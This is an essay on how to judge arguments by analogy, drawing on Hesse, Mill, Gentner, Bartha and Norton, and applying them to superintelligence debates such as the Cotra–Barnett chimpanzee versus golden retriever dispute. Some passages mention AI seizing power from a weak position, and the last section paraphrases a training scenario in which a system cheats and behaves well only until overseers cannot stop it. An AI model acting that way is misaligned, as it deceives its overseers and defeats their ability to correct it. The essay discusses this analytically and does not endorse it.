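# Judging arguments by analogy about superintelligence

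## What an argument by analogy is

An argument by analogy starts from known likenesses between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. Such arguments fill the debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has had one to study, so people reason about it from things they know better. Four comparisons come up again and again:

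- A strong chess engine beats a human player who cannot say beforehand which moves will do it, and from this people conclude that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence.
- Builders who pour concrete over an anthill bear the ants no malice, and from this people conclude that a superintelligence could destroy humanity out of mere indifference.
- News that a more advanced alien species was on its way to Earth would alarm everyone, and from this people conclude that the approach of superintelligence should alarm them too.
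- Small Spanish and Portuguese expeditions took control of far larger societies, and from this people conclude that an AI system could seize power from a weak starting position.

Other people compare AI with ordinary technologies, domesticated animals or failed prophecies of doom, and reach the opposite conclusions. Both sides are arguing by analogy, and philosophers had studied such arguments long before anyone applied them to AI.

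### The form

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann thought meperidine might also dull pain, as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed that it did.

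The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which recounts the case, reduces arguments of this kind to two premises and a conclusion. With S for the familiar case and T for the case in question, they run roughly as follows:

1. S resembles T in respects that people already know about.
2. S also has the feature Q.
3. So, plausibly, T has Q as well, or has something like it, Q*.

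S is the source (morphine) and T is the target (meperidine). Q is the projected feature (relief of pain), which the argument carries over from source to target. "Plausibly" means only that the premises give the conclusion some support. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, so the mice's tails alone did not justify prescribing meperidine.

The phrase "something like it" is needed because the source and target may be too different to share exactly the same feature. A geometer who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter may guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. A box has no perimeter and is not a square, so the geometer has to pair each item in the plane with a counterpart in space: perimeter with surface area, area with volume, and square with cube. An analogy in the strict sense is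 a pairing of this sort, and it need not cover everything in the two cases. Most people who argue by analogy never write the pairing out, but name a few striking similarities and leave the listener to work out the rest.

### Reid's planets and Hesse's table

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made a weaker but more famous argument in 1785. He observed that the other planets resemble Earth in many ways. They orbit the sun and take their light from it, several have moons, and at least some turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too might be home to living creatures.

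The philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966 a way of setting out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Reid's argument, with Mars as the target:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| revolves on its axis | revolves on its axis |
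| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | ⇒ may support life |

The first four rows hold known similarities. The arrow in the last row marks the inference.

Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in a table like this. Horizontal relations run across the columns and are likenesses or differences between an item and its counterpart. For example, Earth has a moon, and Mars has moons. Vertical relations run down a single column, connecting the features of one case, and are typically causal. If having a moon helps make Earth habitable, that is a vertical relation in the Earth column, and the Mars column may or may not have a matching one.

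Reid's evidence is all horizontal. He lists ways in which the planets resemble Earth but doesn't explain how a moon or a daily rotation helps to produce living things. Sunlight, which the table above omits, is the only item on his list with an obvious bearing on life. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes discussed a contrasting argument by analogy, the one by which people infer that others have minds. A person notices that certain of her own acts go with certain states of consciousness, sees similar acts in others, and infers similar states. Keynes thought this argument unusually good because people seem to know directly, in their own case, that conscious states at least sometimes cause acts, whereas elsewhere they only observe that one thing accompanies another. In Hesse's terms, the source column contains a vertical relation that the reasoner knows at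 first hand. One objection is that every instance she has observed is an instance of herself. Keynes replied that this is irrelevant, much as it is irrelevant to a prediction about tomorrow that all the evidence for it lies in the past.

The encyclopedia also uses Keynes's vocabulary for the rows of the table. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Hesse's simplest example, which is enough to explain these terms. Someone wonders whether there might be humans on the moon and draws up three rows. In the first, Earth and the moon are both spherical. In the second, Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none. In the third, Earth has humans and the moon's column has a question mark.

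The shared shape belongs to the positive analogy, the features that source and target are known to share. The atmosphere belongs to the negative analogy, the known differences. The negative analogy also includes features of the target that the source lacks. For example, the moon always keeps the same face towards Earth, but Earth does not always keep the same face towards the moon. Humans belong to the neutral analogy, the features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack. The projected feature always starts in the neutral analogy, because there would be nothing to infer if we already knew whether the target had it. Philosophers who follow Hesse call the projected feature the "hypothetical analogy".

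These terms let us state an argument by analogy more fully than the three lines above do. It is plausible, because of the positive analogy and despite the negative one, that the target has the projected feature. Reid's argument looks weaker in this form. The table for Mars lists no differences, although Mars is smaller than Earth and further from the sun. The neutral analogy is also very large, since Reid's list leaves open whether Mars has seas, soil or breathable air.

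### Swans and line segments

The analogies between morphine and meperidine, squares and cubes, and Earth and Mars all fit this form. So does any bad analogy, because the form requires only that the source and target have something in common, and any two things do. An obvious candidate for a rule to separate good arguments from bad is that each known similarity raises the support for the conclusion and each known difference lowers it, with some support remaining as long as there is at least one similarity.

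The philosopher Peter Achinstein published a counterexample in 1964. It pairs the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, which means having the same length. The two relations have the same logical structure. Both are reflexive (a swan has the same colour as itself), symmetric (if swan A matches swan B in colour, B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, A matches C). The same holds for segments and their lengths.

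Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. By the form of the argument, congruent line segments should tend to gather in groups too, which is absurd. The habits of swans give no reason to expect anything about line segments, because the logical properties of "same colour" have nothing to do with why swans flock. A defender of the rule might claim that the analogy still gives real but minute support, since swans and segments differ in many other ways, but even minute support is too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that some similarities and differences are irrelevant and should not change anyone's estimate at all. It adds that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy.

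### Mill's proportion

In 1843, John Stuart Mill proposed a way to calculate the strength of an argument by analogy. He compared the number of known agreements between the source and the target with the number of known differences. With *a* agreements and *d* differences, the probability that the target shares any further property of the source is, on his account, *a*/(*a* + *d*). For example, if the target agrees with the source in nine of its ten known properties, that probability is 0.9.

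Mill attached two conditions to such arguments. First, properties known to be unconnected with the conclusion do not count, which rules out the swan example. Second, the reasoner must know both cases fairly well, since a few known properties are weak evidence about a vast number of unknown ones. Mill accepted such reasoning about a newly found plant or animal, because botany and zoology supply a lot of background knowledge. He gave little weight to Reid's argument because almost everything about the planets was still unknown.

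Even so, the proportion fails, because there is no fixed way to count properties. Suppose we add two differences to the four similarities in the table for Mars: it is smaller and it is colder. Mill's rule then gives 4/6, or about 0.67, for life on Mars. An advocate can add that the moons of Mars, like Earth's, circle their planet and shine by reflected sunlight, which raises the figure to 6/8, or 0.75. A critic can return to the original list and object that orbiting the sun is just an effect of being subject to gravity, so the two should count as one similarity, and that "smaller" covers three differences: a smaller diameter, a smaller mass and a weaker pull at the surface. That leaves three similarities and four differences, or 3/7, about 0.43. Neither party has said anything false, and no principle of counting shows that either has miscounted.

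Mill himself set aside the counting of resemblances and differences when he discussed the moon. It resembles Earth in many respects and differs in many others, and he allowed that the two might balance if simply counted. But the moon seemed to have no air, clouds or water, and on Earth animals cannot live without these. If anything did live on the moon, he reasoned, it would have to result from causes unlike those at work on Earth, and so from the ways the moon differs from Earth. In that case, each further resemblance makes life there less likely. This is better reasoning than the proportional rule, and it is incompatible with that rule because under it a resemblance can never lower the probability.

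### Who draws up the list

Even if someone solved the counting problem, the step from known properties to unknown ones would still depend on how the known ones came to be known. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod made the assumption behind this step explicit when he proposed treating the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties. They are like balls drawn from an urn, where a white ball stands for a property that the target shares and a black ball for one that it lacks. If only half the balls in a large urn are white, the chance of drawing nine or more white ones in ten is 11/1024, or about one per cent. A person who draws nine white balls in ten has good reason to believe that most of the balls in the urn are white, and to expect that the next one will be white.

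The calculation works for urns because the draws are random, but people who argue by analogy choose which features to mention. An advocate looks for similarities and a critic looks for differences, so the length of either list depends more on how hard its author searched than on what is in the urn. For example, someone who compares humanity under a superintelligence to ants under humans will correctly emphasize the gap in ability, while someone who rejects the comparison will point out, also correctly, that ants did not design humans.

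Honest inquirers have the same trouble. Reid warned that people naturally tend to see more likeness between things than there is. His example was the anatomists of antiquity, who seldom dissected human bodies and relied on four-footed animals that they took to be similar inside. Later anatomists found many resulting mistakes. The ancient anatomists had no thesis to defend and were simply using the bodies available to them. People reasoning about a superintelligence can make the same error, since they must draw their sources from whatever they happen to know.

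### Relevance

All these failures come from ignoring which properties are relevant to the conclusion. The swan example misleads because the shared structure has no bearing on flocking, and Mill's tally does because it gives a missing atmosphere the same weight as a difference in size. Even a fair sample of properties would help little if we wanted to know about one particular property and had reason to think it depended on two or three others.

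Keynes saw that this leaves much to judgement. In *A Treatise on Probability*, he supposed that a reasoner could use previous knowledge to rule out many features as irrelevant to the conclusion. The relevance of other features would remain in doubt, and if the source and target do not agree in these, the argument is weaker the more of them there are. He also thought that people should be suspicious of their own judgements of irrelevance. He believed the only one they hold with much confidence is that mere position in time and space makes no difference.

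Courts have to decide which similarities between cases matter. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. It reasoned that the maker of a product that could foreseeably do harm owes a duty of care to a consumer who has no opportunity to examine it first. An English court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs had caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. By any ordinary count of features, a lift and a crane are more like each other than either is like a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts grouped the lift with the bottle on the single ground that only the workman had been able to examine what injured him.

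The judges could say why that difference mattered, because it came up in the reason given for the original decision. Reid had no such ruling to consult about life on Mars, and there is none on superintelligence. Outside a courtroom, what determines which likenesses and differences are relevant?

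## What makes an argument by analogy strong or weak

Four answers have been especially influential. The psychologist Dedre Gentner judges an analogy by whether the source and target share a system of relations, and Mary Hesse judged it by whether they share causes. The philosopher Paul Bartha first examines how the source's other features are connected to the feature being projected onto the target. John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that no general answer exists and that each argument rests on particular facts about its subject. An example about microbes in Antarctica shows how well these answers work.

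### Shared systems of relations

People who hear that a battery is like a reservoir understand that both store energy and release it to power other things. They ignore shape, and the comparison would be no better if reservoirs were cylindrical like batteries. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) proposed a psychological theory of how people pick out the features that matter, and this theory also suggests a standard for judging analogies.

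Gentner distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute belongs to a single object, as in "the sun is yellow." A relation holds between two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun." Higher-order relations connect whole statements. In "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it," for example, "causes" connects a statement about attraction to a statement about revolving.

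On this theory, people interpret an analogy by pairing objects in the source with objects in the target, dropping the attributes and trying to keep the relations. They don't keep every relation. They prefer those that belong to a connected system, with higher-order relations holding it together, and Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. Her main example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron:

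| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) | Why it does or doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | – | an attribute of one object |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | part of the system |
| The planet is some distance from the sun | The electron is some distance from the nucleus | part of the system |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | part of the system |
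| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | part of the system |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | – | a relation outside the system |

"More massive than" and "hotter than" have the same form, but only mass has a place in the system. In the solar system, Newton's laws link attraction, distance, mass and motion:

*F* = *GMm*/*R*² = *ma* = *MA*

*F* is the attraction between the sun and the planet, *R* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. *M* and *A* are the sun's mass and acceleration, and *m* and *a* are the planet's. Changing one quantity changes others. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would accelerate more and revolve around the planet. Rutherford's atom obeys equations of the same form, except that electric charges replace the masses in the formula for the attraction. Temperature appears in neither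 set of equations, so people don't apply "hotter than" to the atom. They don't need to know the equations, since a rough sense that force, mass and motion are related is often enough.

Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use a bathtub to explain how an analogy produces new conclusions. Water flowing into the tub corresponds to emissions of carbon dioxide into the atmosphere, and water draining away corresponds to its removal. The pairing has to be one-to-one, so the drain can't stand for both emissions and removal. If two relations match, the things they relate must match as well. Suppose someone knows that the amount of water falls only when more drains out than comes in, but has no matching fact about the atmosphere. The analogy suggests that the amount of carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions, which Gentner calls a candidate inference. Facts about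 bubble bath don't carry over to the atmosphere, because bubble bath has no connection with the flow in and out.

The inferences an analogy suggests can be false, so Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists ways to check them. They must fit a consistent pairing between the two cases and must not contradict what people already know about the target. If the reasoner has a particular goal, the inferences should also be relevant to it.

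Systematicity is an unreliable measure of how strong an argument is. Achinstein's swans and line segments share an abstract structure that supports no conclusion. Surface resemblance, which Gentner's rules discard, can be good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes, which have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to show who owns which pot when several of them share a kiln, which suggests that the Moche marks had the same purpose. Much of the support for this comes from how the marks look. The philosopher Schlimm raised a different problem in 2008. In an example from algebra, a single relation matches perfectly under several pairings of the objects, and systematicity gives no basis for choosing between them.

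The measure also depends on how someone describes the two cases. Gentner's diagrams represent how people interpret a situation, and different people interpret the same situation differently. An advocate who describes both a chess game and a war in terms of "moves", "resources" and "defeat" has already done most of the matching. Gentner and her colleagues have since written software that builds descriptions from ordinary text, but the writer of the text still chooses the words.

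### Shared causes

Hesse's theory dates from 1966 and concerns arguments in the sciences. It sets three conditions for an acceptable argument, which come roughly to this:

- The source and target share some observable features.
- Causal relations in the source connect the shared features with the projected one, and there is no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target.
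- Nobody has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source.

Hesse called observable similarities a material analogy. For example, people knew that echoes resemble reflections long before they had a detailed theory of sound or light. A formal analogy consists of shared mathematics. By Ohm's law, Δ*v* = *iR*, the voltage difference across a wire equals the current times a constant, and by Poiseuille's law, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow of fluid times a constant. Hesse didn't think a formal analogy was enough by itself.

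Hesse's causal condition rules out the argument from swans to line segments. Her last condition explains how a good analogy can later become unacceptable. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. The amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, and this is central to the theory of fluids. Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

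All three conditions are too strict. Mathematicians argue by analogy about objects that have neither observable features nor causes. Even in the sciences, a reliable correlation can support an analogy when no cause is known. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path, its crackle and its sulphurous smell. Metal points attract the electrical fluid, so he asked whether they would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but his guess was reasonable because they were strongly correlated.

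Whether a difference between the source and target is essential depends on what someone is trying to infer, so we can't settle it by looking at the two alone. For example, a box has a third dimension that a rectangle lacks, and it is hard to think of a more essential difference between two shapes. But a geometer who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter still reasons well in guessing that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

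### The connection within the source

In his 2010 articulation model, Bartha makes this dependence explicit with two requirements. First, there must be a prior association, which is a clear link within the source between the shared features and the projected feature. The link may be a cause, a proof, an explanation, a function or a statistical correlation. Second, there must be potential for generalization, which means that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of link could hold in the target.

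Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, applies the model to rectangles and boxes. Here the prior association is a proof. If a rectangle with a fixed perimeter has sides *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* equals a constant *c*, and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Calculus shows that the area is greatest when *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* is also *c*/2, so the rectangle is a square.

Next, we list what the proof uses: the formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and the calculus test for a maximum. For boxes, the counterparts are the formulas for volume and surface area (or total edge length), the assumption that the surface area or edge length is fixed, and a similar test for functions of two variables. Since every item has a counterpart, the guess about the cube is plausible before anyone has proved it. It is also true, whichever of the two quantities we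 fix.

If the box has no lid, its surface area is *xy* + 2*xz* + 2*yz*, where *z* is the height. The proof for rectangles relied on a perimeter that counts both sides alike, but this formula counts the height differently from the length and width. For a given surface area, the lidless box with the greatest volume is only half as tall as it is wide. The missing lid is a critical difference, meaning one that removes something the prior association depends on. Adding a third dimension is not a critical difference, even though it sounds like a bigger change.

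Bartha turns this into a test. The critical factors are the features that the prior association depends on. An argument passes if we know that at least one critical factor has a counterpart in the target, and we don't know of any that lacks one. Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate putting the argument to a polite but moderately sceptical critic, who may dispute the list of factors and how they are paired with features of the target. If the argument passes, its conclusion is a serious possibility and deserves investigation, but it isn't necessarily probable.

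He defends this modest result by imagining a time when you knew no more about the source than you now know about the target. You would know that some of the critical factors were present, but not whether the rest were, or whether the source had the projected feature. You shouldn't dismiss the feature at that point, since you might later learn that the source has it. You are in the same position with the target today, so you shouldn't dismiss the feature there either.

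The test may still be too easy to pass. Bartha concedes in his encyclopedia entry that the model could be too vague or too permissive. An unknown factor doesn't count against the argument, so the less we know about the target, the fewer critical differences we can find. An advocate needs only one known similarity among the critical factors, but a critic of an analogy about superintelligence must establish a difference in a system that nobody has built. We therefore learn less from a passed test about superintelligence than from one about a new drug that chemists have analysed.

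### Facts in place of a formula

Norton rejects the search for conditions of this kind. In his view, every general scheme for reasoning by analogy lets in bad arguments, and each repair still leaves some judgments to intuition. One of his slogans is "All induction is local", and he holds that a good argument by analogy is justified by a "fact of analogy", which is some fact that covers both the source and the target, together with further facts about the target.

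Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that bright points appeared on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and later merged with it. On Earth, the highest peaks catch the sun before dawn while the plains below are still in shadow. Galileo concluded that the points were mountains, and he made a reasonably good estimate of their height. For Norton, the fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight form the shadows in both places. The bright points supply the further fact about the moon. Galileo took a risk in accepting that the patterns of light and dark had the same origin in both places, but once he did, he no longer needed a list of similarities between the Earth and the moon, because the Earth was just a convenient example of an uneven body lit from one side.

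Bartha agrees that Norton's account of Galileo's reasoning is right. He objects that the account works only if people can identify the fact of analogy, have separate evidence for it and aren't trying to establish that fact. In the geometry example, a general theorem covers squares, cubes and their counterparts in higher dimensions, but mathematicians reach it after making the guess about cubes. On Norton's account, they would start from the theorem.

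Bartha's other main example comes from nineteenth-century physics. Hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies, and Stokes and Stoney suggested that atoms might vibrate like tuning forks or strings. If so, the frequencies should be in whole-number ratios. This turned out to be wrong, but many people had found it plausible, and it gave them something definite to look for. Apart from the analogy, there was no evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. By Norton's standard, the argument was therefore unjustified even at the time, which Bartha thinks is too harsh.

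Bartha concedes that no universal logic of analogy exists, and that in nearly every case where the conclusion proves true, someone eventually finds a fact that covers both source and target. He and Norton disagree mainly about what people may reasonably think before that fact is found. Norton's demand is still useful for arguments about superintelligence, because it gives their advocates a specific thing to look for, namely a principle that covers both ants and humans, or both chess players and governments. If someone can state and defend such a principle, the argument can rest on it. Otherwise, the comparison may still be worth investigating, but it has much less support than Galileo's had.

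### Knowing everything that matters

The strongest possible backing for an analogy would be a complete list of what the projected feature depends on. In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell worked out what follows from having one. They called it a determination rule, and its general form is

*Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ)

Here *Q* is the feature in question, *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the factors that determine it, and *F* is a function that the reasoner need not know. Suppose a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match on all six and the buyer values one at $5,000, the other must be worth $5,000 to her as well. The conclusion follows with certainty, even if she couldn't say how much a scratch or an extra thousand miles lowers the value.

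This also shows how an analogy can add information that a general rule lacks. Someone who knew that all cars of this description are worth $5,000 wouldn't need to look at the first car, but the determination rule gives no price by itself, so the first car's price is still needed.

Such rules are seldom available. Schaumann had no list of everything that determines whether a compound relieves pain. Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing all the relevant attributes, and a main aim is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Finding and defending a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Nobody has such a rule for what a superintelligence would do, so no analogy can settle that question the way the price of one used car can settle the price of another.

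### When a closer match makes a weaker argument

The accounts so far differ over which similarities between two cases are relevant. An example from 1993 raises the possibility that a similarity can be relevant and still count against the conclusion. McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and that simple life might therefore exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, as Antarctica is, but it was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. This raises the question of whether the Antarctic microbes give more support to life on Mars now or to life on Mars then.

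Today's Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is also cold. But cold makes life harder, and the microbes in Antarctica survive in spite of it. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) call this kind of factor a preventive cause, which stops something from happening, as opposed to a generative cause, which makes something happen. Ancient Mars was a better place for life because it was less cold, and so less like Antarctica.

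Antarctica and Mars are both cold, but cold hinders life, so this similarity shouldn't strengthen an argument from life in Antarctica to life on Mars today. Under Mill's proportion it does, because the shared cold counts as one more agreement. It also does under the systematicity principle, because cold belongs to the network of causes that bear on life in Antarctica, and a target that shares it matches more of that system. The principle doesn't distinguish causes that promote an outcome from causes that prevent it.

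Hesse's conditions do include causes, but they don't make clear whether an obstacle counts as an essential property of the source. If it does, ancient Mars fails her test because it lacked something that would have made life more difficult. A determination rule doesn't help either. Temperature would certainly be one of the determining factors, and since Antarctica and ancient Mars have different temperatures, we could infer nothing about ancient Mars from the rule. Norton would look for a fact about both places, such as how much cold microbes can survive. That fact would give the right answer, but someone has to discover it first.

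Bartha's model handles the case best because it starts with how microbes live in the lakes. They overcome the cold rather than depend on it, so the warmth of ancient Mars isn't a critical difference. But an argument can only pass or fail under the model, and both versions could pass. To see that ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, we have to return to the causes and consider whether each one makes life more or less likely. The cold that the lakes share with today's Mars is still useful for answering anyone who claims that today's Mars is simply too cold for life.

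In 2008 Lee and Holyoak tested whether people reason in this way by asking them about pairs of imaginary animals. The first animal in each pair had two properties that each tended to cause some effect, a third that tended to prevent it, and the effect itself. The second animal shared some or all of the first three properties, and participants judged how likely it was to have the effect. When it shared the preventive property, they rated the two animals as more similar but thought the effect less likely.

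Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, repeated the experiment with 70 undergraduates. About half rated similarity, and the others rated how likely the effect was. These were the average ratings:

| What the second animal shared | Similarity | Likelihood of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes and the preventive property | 7.53 | 74.4 |
| Both causes only | 6.35 | 89.4 |
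| One cause and the preventive property | 5.01 | 46.1 |

The animal that shared everything ranked first for similarity but only second for the effect. Lee and Holyoak concluded that theories of analogy must include people's knowledge of causes. Colhoun and Gentner disagreed. They gave 22 other students a list of possible inferences about the second animal, which included the causal links themselves as well as the effect. Of all these inferences, the students endorsed 81 per cent for the animal that shared everything, 54 per cent for the one that shared only the two causes, and 41 per cent for the remaining one. This is the same order as for similarity. Colhoun and Gentner think analogy carries the causal links over to the new animal, and people then use ordinary causal reasoning to work out whether it has the effect. In 2025, Gentner still listed the question as a controversy.

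The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone judging an argument. Both sides think that people use their knowledge of causes to predict the effect, and an argument about superintelligence nearly always concerns a particular effect. In the experiments, the researchers invented animals and told participants what caused what. The results show that people can set similarity aside when they are told the causes, but in debates about AI nobody supplies the causes in advance.

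Holyoak and his colleagues later found, however, that losing a preventive cause can lower people's confidence in the conclusion when it is unclear which parts of the source and target correspond. This fits their view that causal relations also help people work out which parts correspond.

### Five questions

None of the four accounts is enough alone, but together they suggest what to ask about any argument by analogy, including those about superintelligence.

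1. What exactly is the conclusion? "A superintelligence could destroy humanity through indifference" needs much less support than "a superintelligence would destroy humanity through indifference". Critics of the same argument sometimes have different conclusions in mind. Reid's argument about the planets, which Mill discounted, struck the philosopher Susan Stebbing as "suggestive" because Reid claimed so little.

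2. What produces it in the source? The answer should name a cause, or at least a correlation as strong as Franklin's. It should also cover anything that worked against the outcome. If the advocate can only list further likenesses, the argument has no prior association and the likenesses don't help.

3. Do we know that the target has those causes? Each one may be present, absent or unknown. Under Bartha's test, a conclusion can deserve investigation while most of its causes are unknown. Someone who wants to call the conclusion likely has to find out about them.

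4. Which differences block the conclusion, and which strengthen it? A difference that removes a cause can block it, and one that removes an obstacle makes it more likely. Suppose that a conquering expedition succeeded although it was months away from any reinforcements. If an AI system would not face that delay, the comparison is stronger for the difference. Many differences do neither, and we can ignore them.

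5. Why did people choose this source? An advocate may have picked it because it leads to the right conclusion, and even an honest reasoner tends to think first of cases that look like the target. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to write a persuasive analogy about a situation that had the same underlying structure as a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of them used the film. When it didn't, only 30 per cent did. Stories about machines that rebel may therefore come to mind more easily than cases that have more in common with AI underneath. It helps to look for other cases in which the same causes were at work, especially any that turned out differently.

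## Chimpanzees or golden retrievers: showing a possibility and giving evidence for it

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risks for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked which mental pictures of AI she thought worth highlighting, she compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming and its keepers may do everything right, but it could still "tear off your face when it's an adult". She mentioned stories of primatologists who raised chimps at home and took them on walks and to the grocery store, until one day something frightened the chimp and it killed the person who had been like its parent. A dispute began when someone looked for a case that had turned out differently.

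In January 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. People raise both animals from infancy, and retrievers rarely hurt anyone. He suspected that the retriever would have undermined her thesis.

Barnett didn't object to all analogies. He listed three things that people use them for:

- explaining a new concept to someone
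- evoking a picture in someone's head
- supplying one case in a reference class, which is a set of past cases whose outcomes help people estimate the outcome of a new one

An analogy can explain an idea well or evoke a vivid picture and still be a bad argument. A case in a reference class can support a conclusion, but Barnett thought the support was weak until someone had searched for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that suit the speaker. He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows that an AI system could end up with goals its makers didn't intend, which is called misalignment, but he saw no reason to think it shows that misalignment is likely.

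Barnett's complaint depends on a distinction between illustrative and evidential analogies. An illustrative analogy explains an idea or shows that something is possible, while an evidential one gives a reason to think something is more likely. The same sentence about a chimp can be either, and he thought listeners often take an illustration as evidence, whatever the speaker intended.

Barnett made the same complaint about a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people today pursue other things, so a system that developers train for one goal may end up pursuing another. He asked why nobody compares training with what a person learns within a lifetime instead. He also cited the objection of Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, that the evolutionary comparison treats humans as one system that trained in the ancestral environment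 and then moved to the modern one. But a person born today learns from scratch in the modern environment, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs. A defender of the comparison answered that genes are the most fixed thing about a person and come almost entirely from ancestral conditions, so a lifetime's learning is more like the lighter adjustments that developers make after the main training. Both comparisons match something in how developers train AI. Choosing between them would require knowing which part of training fixes a system's goals.

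### What separates the two animals

The choice of animal raises a similar problem. Cotra did give reasons for hers, and they show which features of the chimp she was relying on:

| | Chimpanzee | Golden retriever | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people raise it? | yes | yes | yes, in a loose sense |
| Did people select its temperament? | no | yes, over many generations | training selects for behaviour that earns rewards |
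| Does it understand physical objects roughly as people do? | probably | probably | probably |
| Could it overpower its keeper? | yes | rarely | a superintelligence could |
| Is it safe as an adult? | no | usually | unknown |

Wiblin had brought up the opposite view, that AI is a tool like a toaster, and Cotra suggested Google Maps as a fairer version of it. She rejected the comparison because programmers decide what Google Maps should do and write code to match, whereas developers produce AI systems through an automated search that they don't understand in detail. To her, this process "feels much more like breeding or raising". She expected AI systems to share most human concepts, since they learn from human words, but she worried about their goals. A chimp probably has much the same sense of objects as its keeper, but it also has impulses that the keeper neither shares nor understands.

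"Breeding or raising" covers both animals, however. The keepers in her stories raised their chimps but had not bred them, whereas people have both bred and raised retrievers. One critic told Barnett that the retriever was the more selectively chosen example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and each took a long time. Barnett answered that the lack of selective breeding is a huge weakness in the chimp analogy. He thought training, which repeatedly adjusts a system towards behaviour its developers want, was much closer to selective breeding than to taking an animal out of the wild. The critic's count of species is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody ever tried to breed most of them for gentleness, while developers always select for something.

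What breeders and AI developers select for matters more. Breeders judge a dog by its behaviour, and a dog can't do much to hide its temperament from them. Elsewhere in the interview, Cotra described a training process in which behaviour is a poor guide to motives. A system knows more than its overseers, who reward whatever looks good to them. When they catch it cheating, they punish it, and it then behaves well until it finds an opportunity they couldn't stop it from taking. If training works like that, selecting for good behaviour doesn't select for good motives, and the retriever is a poor comparison. The chimp is a poor comparison if training does shape motives. We can't find out how training works by studying either animal.

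### Making one point at a time

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Barnett was criticising the wrong thing. Byrnes judges an analogy by whether it makes a specific point. His physics textbook compares electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and Shakespeare compared a young man to a summer's day, although these things differ in most respects. Byrnes thinks future AI will be like domesticated animals in some ways and very unlike them in others, and he would say the same of aliens and today's language models. He therefore rejects the question of which of the three future AI will resemble most overall.

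Byrnes took the same position in an argument about whether pandemic risk is a good analogy for AI risk. Whether he and his opponent are more alike than different depends on the purpose of the question. Their hearts work in nearly the same way, but they may have quite different tastes in films. Similarly, a person might cite weak preparations for future pandemics, even after COVID-19, to show that governments could neglect the dangers of AI even after a serious accident. This is a claim about governments, so replying that AI is nothing like a virus misses the point.

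Cotra's comparison meets this standard better than Barnett allowed. Her point was that an animal can understand the world much as its keeper does and still have different motives. The chimp is a real example of this, and a gentle retriever doesn't refute it. However, as Byrnes's opponent said in the argument about pandemics, careful people can take only the intended point from an analogy, but many people don't. Someone who hears about the chimp may also come away thinking that AI systems are wild or will attack in a panic, neither of which Cotra had argued.

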